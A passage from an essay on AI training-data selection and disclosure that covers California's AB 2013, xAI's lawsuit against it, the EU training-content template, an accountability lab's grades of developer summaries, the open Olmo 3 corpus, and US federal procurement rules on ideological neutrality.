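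Each of the other terms can be large. Anthropic made character training an explicit part of fine-tuning with Claude 3, and *RLHF Book* quotes the company's statement that the method relies on researchers "closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior". *Character training side effects* found that most models trained this way acquire the intended values, along with some unintended ones. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, points out that particular groups of people write the written rules for models, so the models may reflect those people's cultural perspectives. A company's staff could pass on their preferences through these rules even if the model's pretraining data were identical to everyone else's.

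Grok differs from other models at least partly because of its system prompt, since the version that xAI sold without its editorial instructions gave answers much like those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The effects of software outside the model can also be mistaken for the model's own character. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 refused many more biology questions than Claude Sonnet 4, including a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. They attribute this mainly to a separate safety classifier that Anthropic attached to Opus 4.

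Models can develop different personalities by chance, even when their pretraining data is the same. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, and let it choose its own reward after each answer. One model became a Party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, and another produced hyphenated nonsense. All 60 runs started from the same model, so differences in pretraining data played no part. Zhong calls it a toy project, and no developer would train a product this way.

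Similarity between models is just as hard to interpret. Two companies' models may agree because both companies used Common Crawl, because both paid annotators to reward the same polite answers, or because one model was trained on the other's output. Training on another model's output, such as the GPT-3.5 refusals in WildChat, makes assistants more alike and could hide a real difference in the web pages and books their developers chose.

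### Comparisons that could isolate it

Open models allow better comparisons, because researchers can see the training text, test the base model directly and control what happens to it afterwards. Some of these comparisons would need only new questions for models that already exist:

| Comparison | What it removes or holds constant | What differs besides the text |
|---|---|---|
| Base models of Llama, Gemma and Qwen | Post-training, written rules, system prompts | Design, size, training procedure |
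| Base models of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | The same, plus the developer | Design, training procedure |
| Talkie and its modern twin | Design | Little in pretraining, though the texts are a century apart |
| The four *Alignment Pretraining* models | Design, training procedure, post-training | Chance |

Comparing the two OLMo generations would be a quick test of whether the political balance of the training text sets a model's politics. Ceron and colleagues found a stronger left-leaning skew in OLMo 2's corpora than in OLMo 3's, so if it does, the OLMo 2 base model should lean further left. If the OLMo 3 base model leans further left instead, that would be evidence against a simple link, although the models' designs also changed.

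Testing base models does not remove every trace of later training, because a recent base model may already have learned some habits of another company's assistant from synthetic text in midtraining. Researchers could avoid this by testing a copy saved before midtraining, if the developer has released one.

The four *Alignment Pretraining* models are the best-controlled comparison, but their corpora differ only in what they contain about AI. They would suit Zhang's questions about honesty and power, but would be much less suitable for questions about taxes or novels. Those would require the crossed experiment described earlier, training one model design on public web collections such as RefinedWeb, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu.

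Each run cost Tice's team about $35,000, so three runs on each of three corpora would cost about $315,000. The repeated runs would be worth the money because they would show how much models trained on the same text differ by chance. Asking every question in several contexts and formats would show whether any remaining difference between models trained on different corpora was larger than the effect of changing the context or format.

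## What do developers disclose about their data?

Outsiders can run experiments like these only on training text they can obtain. For the assistants most people use, outsiders depend on what developers publish. California has required developers to summarise their training data since January 2026, and since August the European Union has been able to fine those who fail to do so. The resulting documents describe broad kinds of data, but give few reasons for choosing them and no mixture weights.

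### Datasheets and system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that the makers of a dataset should publish a datasheet with it, as electronics manufacturers do for components. The makers first explain why they created the dataset, which team did the work, on whose behalf, and who paid. They later describe how they sampled from any larger collection and how they cleaned the result. In the same year Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for collections of language. A data statement opens with a curation rationale, in which the makers explain which texts they included and what they were trying to achieve. They also describe the people who wrote and labelled the text.

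A developer could not complete either document in full for a modern corpus, because nobody could describe the people who wrote billions of web pages. The developer could still answer the questions about purpose and staff, and those answers would help to show whether the preferences of the people who select the data affect what they select.

Leading developers publish system cards or model cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks and include a short passage on training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) calls OpenAI's passage for GPT-5 and Google's for Gemini 3 "very brief". Anthropic says that its web crawler follows website owners' instructions and avoids password-protected pages. But Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* found that the company's privacy documentation did not identify the specific sources it had used for Claude 4.

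The Stanford report is part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed some criteria and added companies, so the lower average does not mean that every developer became more secretive.

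### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022, and it applies again when a developer substantially changes a system, for example by fine-tuning it. According to the legislature's analysis, as described in Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the law is meant to let consumers compare competing systems and decide how much to trust them.

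Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an alert from a law firm, lists the twelve items it must cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. roughly how many data points they contain
4. what types of data points they contain
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
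6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified them, and for what purpose
10. the period of collection
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

To fully explain the purpose of its data cleaning, a developer would have to describe what its filters were designed to detect. The list of disclosures does not include the data mixture, the sources the developer rejected or the people who made these decisions.

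The Act does not define "high-level". According to Conventus Law, the Act also has no compliance mechanism and no provision to protect trade secrets. The state's attorney general would presumably have to enforce it by suing under California's general law against unfair business practices.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* runs to about 250 words. Anthropic's statement is longer and goes through the items in order. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, quotes much of it and compares it with the statute. The two companies' answers to eight of the items were:

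| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, third-party partners, users, human trainers and researchers | Public web pages from its own crawler, third parties, users, human evaluators |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Types | Text, images, audio, audiovisual content | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data |
| Copyright | Some may be protected, some is in the public domain | Some may be subject to other people's rights, some is in the public domain |
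| Consumer information | May be included | May be included if web pages or acquired datasets contain it |
| Period of collection | Since about 2018, continuing | Varies, with a reference to each model's system card |
| First use | 2021 | No date |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

Neither company names any datasets. Anthropic's figure of billions of tokens is also far too low for a recent Claude model. Johnston points out that Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens by 2024, and Anthropic later told the EU that Claude Opus 5 had trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Even if "billions" meant just under a trillion, the difference would be tenfold. Johnston also followed the reference to the system cards and found no collection period in the one for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model.

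Anthropic's statement does not mention the millions of printed books the company bought and scanned, although the *Bartz* order had described them publicly six months before the law took effect. Johnston acknowledges that Anthropic might count books scanned by a contractor as third-party data, but someone who read only the statement would not learn that the company had sought out books.

An AI-text detector classified Anthropic's entire statement as machine-generated, and the file's title still included the word "DRAFT". The detector could be wrong, and Johnston thinks people wrote OpenAI's and xAI's statements, which are just as vague. But if Claude did draft Anthropic's statement, the wording may tell us little about how the people who selected the data were thinking.

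OpenAI says it uses data to help its systems "better understand human language and the world" and processes the data to improve "performance and accuracy". These reasons would apply to almost any corpus, so they don't explain why OpenAI chose one source over another. According to Goodwin, Anthropic describes using privacy tools to obscure sensitive data. This is a specific purpose for one kind of processing, but it doesn't explain what makes a page worth learning from.

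### xAI's lawsuit

On 29 December 2025, three days before the Act took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block it. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists three constitutional claims. xAI argues that the Act violates the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak, and the Fifth by taking its property, in the form of trade secrets, without payment. It also argues that the Act violates the Fourteenth because the law is too vague for a company to know what it must publish.

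xAI's complaint makes the trade-secret argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI argues that if OpenAI discovered xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and that xAI would do the same in reverse.

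This is plausible, since developers readily reuse each other's public collections. But it is an argument only against naming datasets, and OpenAI and Anthropic have posted statements without naming any. How much xAI could lose therefore depends on whether a court or the attorney general eventually requires more detail. Goodwin adds that many companies regard the selection, composition and cleaning of their data as a "secret recipe", so they would probably object as strongly to explaining a filter or a mixture weight as to naming a source.

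The compelled-speech argument would apply even to facts that xAI's rivals already knew. American courts often let states require businesses to publish plain facts about their products, so the argument's success may depend largely on whether a summary of training data counts as that kind of fact. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, a defence of the law in Tech Policy Press, places it in the same tradition as nutrition labels, which food manufacturers also resisted.

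On 16 January 2026 xAI asked the court for a preliminary injunction to suspend the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March, which left the law in force without finally deciding whether it is constitutional. AI Law Wiki therefore overstates the decision when it calls it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. xAI appealed. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, gave 22 July as the deadline for outside groups' briefs and expected the appeals court's opinion later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

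### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and is meant to provide transparency about training data, including legally protected text. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the duty also covers open-source models. A developer who continues to train a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if there is a material change.

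The template has more specific fields than the Californian list. Three of the filed summaries show how developers fill them in: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the July version of the summary for Grok 4.5 by SpacexAI (formerly xAI).

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.5 |
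|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face | None named |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Most relevant websites | Kinds of site | Kinds of site | Kinds of site |
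| Sources of synthetic data | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and specialised models | Language, vision and speech-to-text models, some unreleased | Its own models, "including Grok" |
| Other sources | Work by hired professionals and vendors | "Acquired physical texts" | Data that the company and others created |
| Other information on processing (optional) | None | None | None |

The field for the amount of text has only three options: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle option covers a ten-thousandfold range, so it would include both talkie's 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931 and Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens.

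The field for websites could reveal much more about selection. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reports that developers must list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled, but that the template doesn't make clear whether this means 10% overall or 10% of each type of content. With such a list, outsiders could count the news outlets on each side of politics, as Ceron and colleagues did for open corpora. The companies gave categories instead of domain names. OpenAI's include technical repositories, government resources and community sites, and Anthropic's include software documentation and "math sites".

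OpenAI and SpacexAI list nearly the same categories in nearly the same order. Their descriptions of language are identical, and both include the phrase "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". One company may have copied the other, or both may have worked from a common draft. A reader can't tell from these passages whether Grok's training text differs from GPT's.

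Some disclosures leave details unexplained. OpenAI says its crawled data dates from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, but in its California statement it says it began collecting data in about 2018. The earlier date may refer to pages that someone else crawled. Anthropic lists no audio among its training data but lists speech-to-text models as a source of synthetic data, which suggests that Claude was trained on transcripts of recordings.

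### The reasons in the summaries

The summaries contain a few reasons for choosing or excluding text:

- OpenAI generated synthetic data partly for subjects, languages and formats in which specialised text was scarce. It also paid experienced professionals to create examples of office work, so that the model would be better at such tasks.
- When deciding which websites to exclude, OpenAI consults the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets for piracy. This is the clearest statement of a filter's target in the three documents.
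- Anthropic "deliberately" included a diverse range of languages, from English and Chinese to Basque and Breton.
- SpacexAI describes its corpus as intentionally broad and mentions a "carefully designated data recipe", without giving any of the recipe.

These reasons concern law, skill and breadth of coverage. OpenAI and SpacexAI both filtered for "quality and safety", but neither they nor Anthropic explain what makes a page good, name the texts that a quality filter learned from or give any mixture weights. The template doesn't specifically require any of this, but developers could volunteer it in the optional field for other information about data processing. OpenAI and Anthropic marked that field as not applicable, and SpacexAI left it blank.

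Anthropic's entry for books reads, in full, "A portion of the data corpus comes from acquired physical texts." This summary is factual, but it omits all the preferences that the *Bartz* record had revealed, such as the wish for writing that an editor would approve of.

Anthropic also states in its summary that it may train on data from its employees' use of internal models. This would let staff influence a model more directly, since the data would include their questions and corrections and perhaps reflect some of their tastes. Anthropic does not disclose how much of this data there is or whether it uses the data in pretraining or post-training.

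### Enforcement since August

The AI Office could not enforce the duty for the first year. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary. The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

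Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They included developers who had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal enquiries. A company that ignores a formal request risks a second request and then a fine. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules themselves.

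*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports 39 summaries in early August. By December the lab had found 80. Some of the additions cover old Microsoft models, so not all of the increase reflects new habits. The lab thinks another 46 models should have a summary but do not. These include Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, two of the three models in Anthropic's study of how Claude's values vary, so nobody can compare even the official descriptions of their data.

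The lab grades each summary from A+ to F using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed. As the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* explains, a transparent summary is clear, structured, accurate and consistent, and a useful one lets people understand the training process and act on what they learn. These are some of the grades in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*:

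| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI has scored above C for usefulness. In August the lab complained that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most named Common Crawl without saying which version they used. Common Crawl publishes dated versions, so an outsider who knew the version could at least look at the pages the developer started from. Another problem was that Google wrote one summary for a whole family of models, even when it had trained them quite differently.

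The grades reflect the purposes of the AI Act, and the lab focuses particularly on whether copyright holders could use a summary to assert their rights. A developer could get an A+ by listing every source precisely, without explaining why it chose those sources.

### What an open corpus reveals

The Allen Institute for AI has published the training text for Olmo 3, a corpus called Dolma 3, together with the code that processed it. Outsiders can therefore answer questions that the legal summaries leave open:

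| Question | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Which pages did the developer use? | Kinds of website | Anyone can search the text |
| What share did each source have? | Not disclosed | 76% general web, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, 3% other |
| How often did the developer repeat favoured pages? | Not disclosed | Up to seven times |
| What did the filters remove? | Illegal content, personal data and undefined low quality | The code contains every rule |
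| Why this mixture? | Breadth of coverage | The best predicted scores on published tests |
| Who decided? | Not disclosed | A list of authors |

Anyone can use the published totals to calculate how much weight each source had in Olmo 3's training. Outsiders have only a lower limit on the total number of tokens used to train GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI trained on the reference works in its data once or ten times.

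Open text also lets people look for things the developer didn't think to report. Ceron and colleagues could count left-leaning and right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 without asking permission. Deas and colleagues could measure how much African American Language a word list had removed from C4 because both the unfiltered and filtered versions were available. The EU template has no field for either result. The Allen Institute also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in its training text, so a user can check where a suspicious phrase may have come from.

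With the processing code, a researcher can run the Olmo 3 filters on a sample of Common Crawl, then change one rule or one set of reference texts and see which pages are added or removed. If several people each adjusted the filters toward the same stated goal, comparing their selections would directly test whether their preferences affect which pages are kept.

Publishing everything also shows where a developer got its standards. A reader who objects to a rule that the Olmo 3 team borrowed from another collection can trace it to the people who first wrote it.

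Open releases are limited evidence about the most widely used assistants. The developers at the top of the lab's table are mostly research groups and smaller companies, and Olmo 3 was trained on less text than OpenAI, Anthropic or SpacexAI reports using. Those three companies' filters may be quite different from the Allen Institute's.

Even a complete corpus contains only the results of its makers' decisions. The sources they considered and rejected are missing unless they list them separately, as Droste and colleagues did for their German and English model. The team's disagreements and a member's reasons for trusting a particular test are missing too. A datasheet would at least identify the team and its purpose. The internal messages in *Bartz* are still the most informative source on the taste of the people who choose the data, and Anthropic released those because authors sued it.

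## Should developers answer for these choices, and to whom?

Neither California's disclosure law nor the EU's template requires a developer to explain in any detail why it prefers some texts to others. A developer is accountable for its choice of text only if it owes an explanation to someone who can question it and act on it. That someone could be a user who switches to another model, a researcher, an auditor, a court or a government, and each would need different information.

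### The case for an explanation

A company's choice of training text can affect everyone who uses its models, and users have little chance to notice or correct the effect. Newspaper editors also choose what many people read, but readers can see what the paper prints and buy a different one. Someone who asks a chatbot about rent control cannot see which essays on rent control its developer kept. Instructing the model is only a partial remedy, since Debevc and colleagues found that telling a model to be a centrist softened its economic answers more than it changed their direction.

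Only a few people seem to choose pretraining data, although there is little public evidence for this. If they share a taste, they may not notice it, even when they leave most of the selection to software.

Developers also publicly describe the character they intend their models to have. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave. In the training-data summaries they publish under EU law, neither company explains how it chooses pretraining text to suit that character. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining text about AI changed an assistant's choices even after post-training, so the public statements may leave out one cause of the character they describe. A company might reply that it selects text only for test scores and leaves character to post-training, but outsiders would still learn from that reply which stage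 of training to examine.

### Contents and reasons

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that publishing more about what a corpus contains would not be enough, because a list of contents gives little insight into why a developer included something or how anyone could contest the decision. In Orr's account, people build datasets by trial and improvisation, and their early decisions affect everything that follows. They write the documentation afterwards and present the work as a tidy sequence of steps. Readers cannot see where the makers hesitated or had alternatives, so the decisions look inevitable. Yet the reasons behind those decisions help determine whose writing is included and who bears any harm.

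Orr gives web crawlers as one example. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run their own, and outsiders do not know how the crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Earlier research on crawlers suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions.

For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford interviewed people who had created datasets for machine learning. The interviewees had limited resources, relied on shortcuts to compile data and judge its quality, and were ambivalent about who was accountable for the result. Orr and Crawford conclude that datasets reflect their creators' judgements and trade-offs. This supports the first step of the argument, that people's preferences affect the text they select, but only in general terms, because the interviewees worked on many kinds of data, including satellite images,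 and because a shortcut taken for lack of money doesn't reflect anyone's values.

Orr is right that a dataset's contents do not reveal the reasons for choosing them. Written reasons can expose a deliberate preference, but unintended effects show up only in the data or the model. Google's researchers could have explained exactly why they banned certain words from C4 without mentioning African American Language, because nobody meant to remove it. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* makes a compatible point about lists of sources, which it calls insufficient for full accountability but necessary for other forms of governance. Odrozek, in *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, goes further and argues that open datasets make the choices "visible and contestable". Open datasets do make the choices visible, but contesting them is harder, because an outsider who disagrees with a filter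 may not be able to afford to train a model without it.

### Objections

Companies object first that explaining their choices would reveal trade secrets. This is a serious objection to publishing mixture weights or the names of unusual sources, which a rival could copy. It is a weaker objection to giving general reasons, since a rival would have gained little from learning that Anthropic liked well-edited books.

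Copyright is a bigger obstacle. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* reports that developers, including public-interest ones, commonly cite the threat of lawsuits as a reason for sharing less about their data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, add that a developer may rationally prefer the penalty for inadequate disclosure to the greater liability that a frank account could bring. Written reasons would increase this risk. In *Bartz*, Anthropic's internal praise for good writing became evidence. If developers had to record such reasons, staff might write only what a lawyer would approve, unless the law also limited how plaintiffs could use the records.

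Another objection is that making developers answer for their choices threatens editorial freedom. Publishers and anthologists choose texts without having to justify themselves, and a state that can demand their reasons can intimidate them. xAI relies on a related principle when it claims that California's law compels it to speak. A rule requiring developers to explain their judgement about what deserves reading would probably be harder to defend in an American court than one requiring plain facts about sources. The objection is a strong one against letting officials punish a selection they dislike, but much weaker against independent testing or expecting companies to explain themselves voluntarily.

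No developer could show that its corpus was neutral. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true political neutrality is impossible, because people disagree about what is neutral and because moderate opinions are political positions too. That rules out neutrality as a legal standard, but a developer can still explain a choice without claiming that it was neutral, as Droste and colleagues did for their German and English model.

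A sceptic could add that individual curators may not matter much, since Ceron and colleagues found similar politics in corpora from different organisations. If engineers' tastes have little effect, making every engineer justify them would waste time and invade their privacy. This is a good reason to ask developers about their decisions rather than about how staff vote or what they read. It is also a reason to start with the kinds of decision, such as removing text about AI or banning words, that experiments have linked to model behaviour or to the loss of particular groups' writing.

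Finally, testing a model's answers without examining its training data is largely enough to protect users, who see only the answers. Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since developers can correct for the data during training. But behavioural tests detect only the problems somebody thinks to test for, and their results vary with the context of the question. They also cannot show what caused a bias, which a developer needs to know to correct it.

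### Three ways that disclosure can fail

Shen and colleagues compare rules on training data with the nutrition labels on American food, and identify three fallacies in policies of this kind.

They call the first a *specification gap*: the disclosures that a law requires would not achieve the law's aims. To show this, they sort disclosures into levels and work out which level each aim would need. Someone who wants to know whether a model trained on their own name and likeness needs to be able to query the dataset, for example, and a statement that it contains personal information is not enough. They do not include the influence of curators' values among their aims, but the same method works for it:

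| Level of disclosure | What outsiders receive | What it could show about the choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset information | Descriptions of sources, size and filtering | The purposes that the developer admits to |
| Supply-chain information | Who collected, licensed or labelled the data | Whose earlier choices the developer reused |
| Membership access | A yes or no for any given document | Whether particular books or outlets got in |
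| Subset access | Samples or parts of the data | Roughly how politics, subjects and styles balance |
| Full access | All the data used in training | That balance in detail |

California and the EU require only the first two levels. The gap is even wider here than for most of the aims Shen and colleagues discuss, because full access would still omit the rejected sources and the arguments about them.

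An *enforcement gap* exists when nobody checks whether companies comply or tell the truth. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled foods at random and found that 48% had labels with inaccurate vitamin A and C content. It later stopped such sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. The penalty under California's data law would be at most $2,500 per violation, far below the EU's maximum fine.

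This fallacy applies even more to reasons, because motives can't be measured the way a laboratory measures vitamins. Querying a finished model would not reveal whether its developer chose books for their prose or for their low price. The best check is a record that staff made at the time, such as the internal document in *Bartz*, so a duty to give reasons would be worth little unless developers had to keep dated records of them.

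The third fallacy, the *impact gap*, is assuming that accurate disclosures will change what companies do. They may not if readers cannot understand them, if every product has the same fault, or if companies find an easier way to comply. When American food makers had to declare sesame, more of them reported it as an ingredient, because they were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting. A developer could similarly list every respectable purpose for its filters.

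The impact gap applies only partly to pretraining data. Few users would read an account of a quality filter, and those who did would find that many models draw on similar web text. But disclosure can also work through researchers who understand the data and can publish what they find, as Ceron and colleagues did. Shen and colleagues recommend designing rules to help such intermediaries. Developers also copy each other's filters, so exposing a fault in a popular one could improve several models even if users never heard of it.

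### What each remedy would reveal and cost

| Remedy | What it would reveal | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for major decisions | Deliberate preferences and rejected options | Legal exposure, and reasons written to look good |
| Confidential audit | Weights, sources and unintended skews | Expert staff, and findings that the public must take on trust |
| Published ablations | Whether leaving out a source changes a model's values | Many training runs |
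| Behavioural testing | How the finished assistant answers | Little evidence about the cause |
| Public input | What people outside the company would choose | Unrepresentative participants |
| A choice of differently trained models | Which characters users prefer | Large training costs, and models that flatter their users' opinions |

Developers could record their reasons with little work if they did so only for major decisions, such as dropping a source, changing a filter's reference texts or setting the data mixture. A useful entry would give the date, the alternatives, the test results and, if those results did not decide the matter, the argument that prevailed.

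A confidential audit could check such a record without publishing it. An American court has already allowed data owners to inspect OpenAI's training data for unauthorised use of their work. Shen and colleagues warn that a simple search for matching words would miss paraphrases and translations. An auditor interested in values would have to measure stances, subjects and styles, and confirm that the text they were shown was the text used to train the model. To allow this check, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the corpus before training and later prove that every training step used only that data. Researchers are still working on ways to do this for large models.

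Ablations would give the best evidence of cause. Testing five sources, with three runs leaving out each one and three runs using everything, would take 18 runs. That would cost $630,000 at the $35,000 that each of Tice's runs cost, or $49.5 million at the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues estimate for their larger model. Few developers would pay the second figure, and results from the smaller models might not hold in a larger one. Developers could start more cheaply by adding questions about values to ablations they already run for other purposes, such as Anthropic's study of books. The smallest test models, such as ByteDance's with a million parameters, would be too weak to answer these questions.

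Behavioural testing costs far less, even with many wordings and contexts, and outsiders can do it without the developer's permission.

Public input would give more people a say in choosing the data, but a larger group can also have narrow tastes, as OpenAI's reliance on Reddit votes for GPT-2 showed. A properly drawn sample of the public would be fairer, but its members could judge only a few pages or general principles, and engineers would still have to turn their answers into a filter. That filter could again exclude minorities' writing if the majority disliked their dialect or subjects.

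If people could choose among models, they wouldn't all have to agree on a single corpus. But the choice would mean little if the models had different names and system prompts but were trained on nearly the same web text. People might also choose the model that agreed with them, which would satisfy customers without making any developer explain how it selected its training data.

These remedies suit different audiences. Users mostly need to know how a model behaves. Researchers need ablations and samples of the text to find out why. The company could disclose mixture weights and internal disagreements to an auditor bound by confidentiality. This combination would answer much of the trade-secret objection while still letting outsiders check the company's explanation against evidence. It doesn't settle who should appoint the auditor. A government has the power to do so, but it has its own political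 preferences.

### The American government as a customer

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

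The exception allows a developer to build in a point of view openly. The order (Federal Register, 2025) also directed officials to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable.

The White House budget office, OMB, put the order into practice in December 2025. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to write both principles into new contracts for language models and to ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, user guidance, a way to report biased answers, and a model, system or data card. If an agency needs more, it may ask about pretraining and post-training work that affects factual accuracy, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The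 memo does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

These optional questions come closer to asking for reasons than anything in California's law. But the answers go to the agency and concern accuracy and bias, so a vendor would not have to explain why it favoured novels over forum posts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, then spent most of 2026 drafting a standard contract clause. Its treatment of ideology changed a great deal:

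| Version | Contractor's duty | Treatment of ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the principles | Names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma |
| June draft | Ensure that the model follows them | Drops that example, and bans embedding partisan judgements through training data selection and other methods |
| Version effective 19 October | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Drops the ban, but lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

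*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts of the clause. The June draft named the choice of training text as a way to give a model an ideology, and it banned selecting data in order to embed a partisan judgement. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from a trade group for small technology companies, objected that virtually every model would break the rule because every developer selects data intentionally. That misreads the draft, since most developers select data for reasons other than partisanship. ACT argued more convincingly that companies building on someone else's open model could not certify that the original developer had no partisan intention, because they cannot know why it chose its text.

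The word "intentionally" also narrowed the ban. It might have covered a plan like Musk's to rewrite the training corpus, if the aim was partisan, but not a filter that accidentally favoured educated neighbourhoods or removed a dialect. There is much stronger evidence for accidental effects of this kind than for secret political curation.

Civil-liberties groups, including EPIC (2026) and its partners, worried instead that undefined standards of neutrality would let an administration pressure developers to adapt their models to its political aims. The government could test models against undisclosed benchmarks, then end a contract and charge the contractor for part of the cost of removing the model.

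GSA addressed some of these objections in the version now in force. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can still assess models for bias, truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend a model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the shorter clause less open to political misuse, but thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor. The executive order and OMB's memo also remain in effect.

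These rules partly check developers' private values. A requirement to avoid hidden partisan judgements, or to disclose them, would apply equally to a socialist and a libertarian engineer. But the order's title and GSA's first draft singled out views associated with one side, and officials decide what counts as ideological when they run the tests, so they can substitute their own preferences. The effect on pretraining is probably small for now, since the rules cover only federal purchases and a vendor can satisfy a customer much more cheaply by changing the system prompt, as xAI did with its business version of Grok.

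### China's rules on training text

AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) likened the American order to China's state-driven approach. China's rules go much further, because they apply to services for the general public and directly limit what developers may put in a training corpus.

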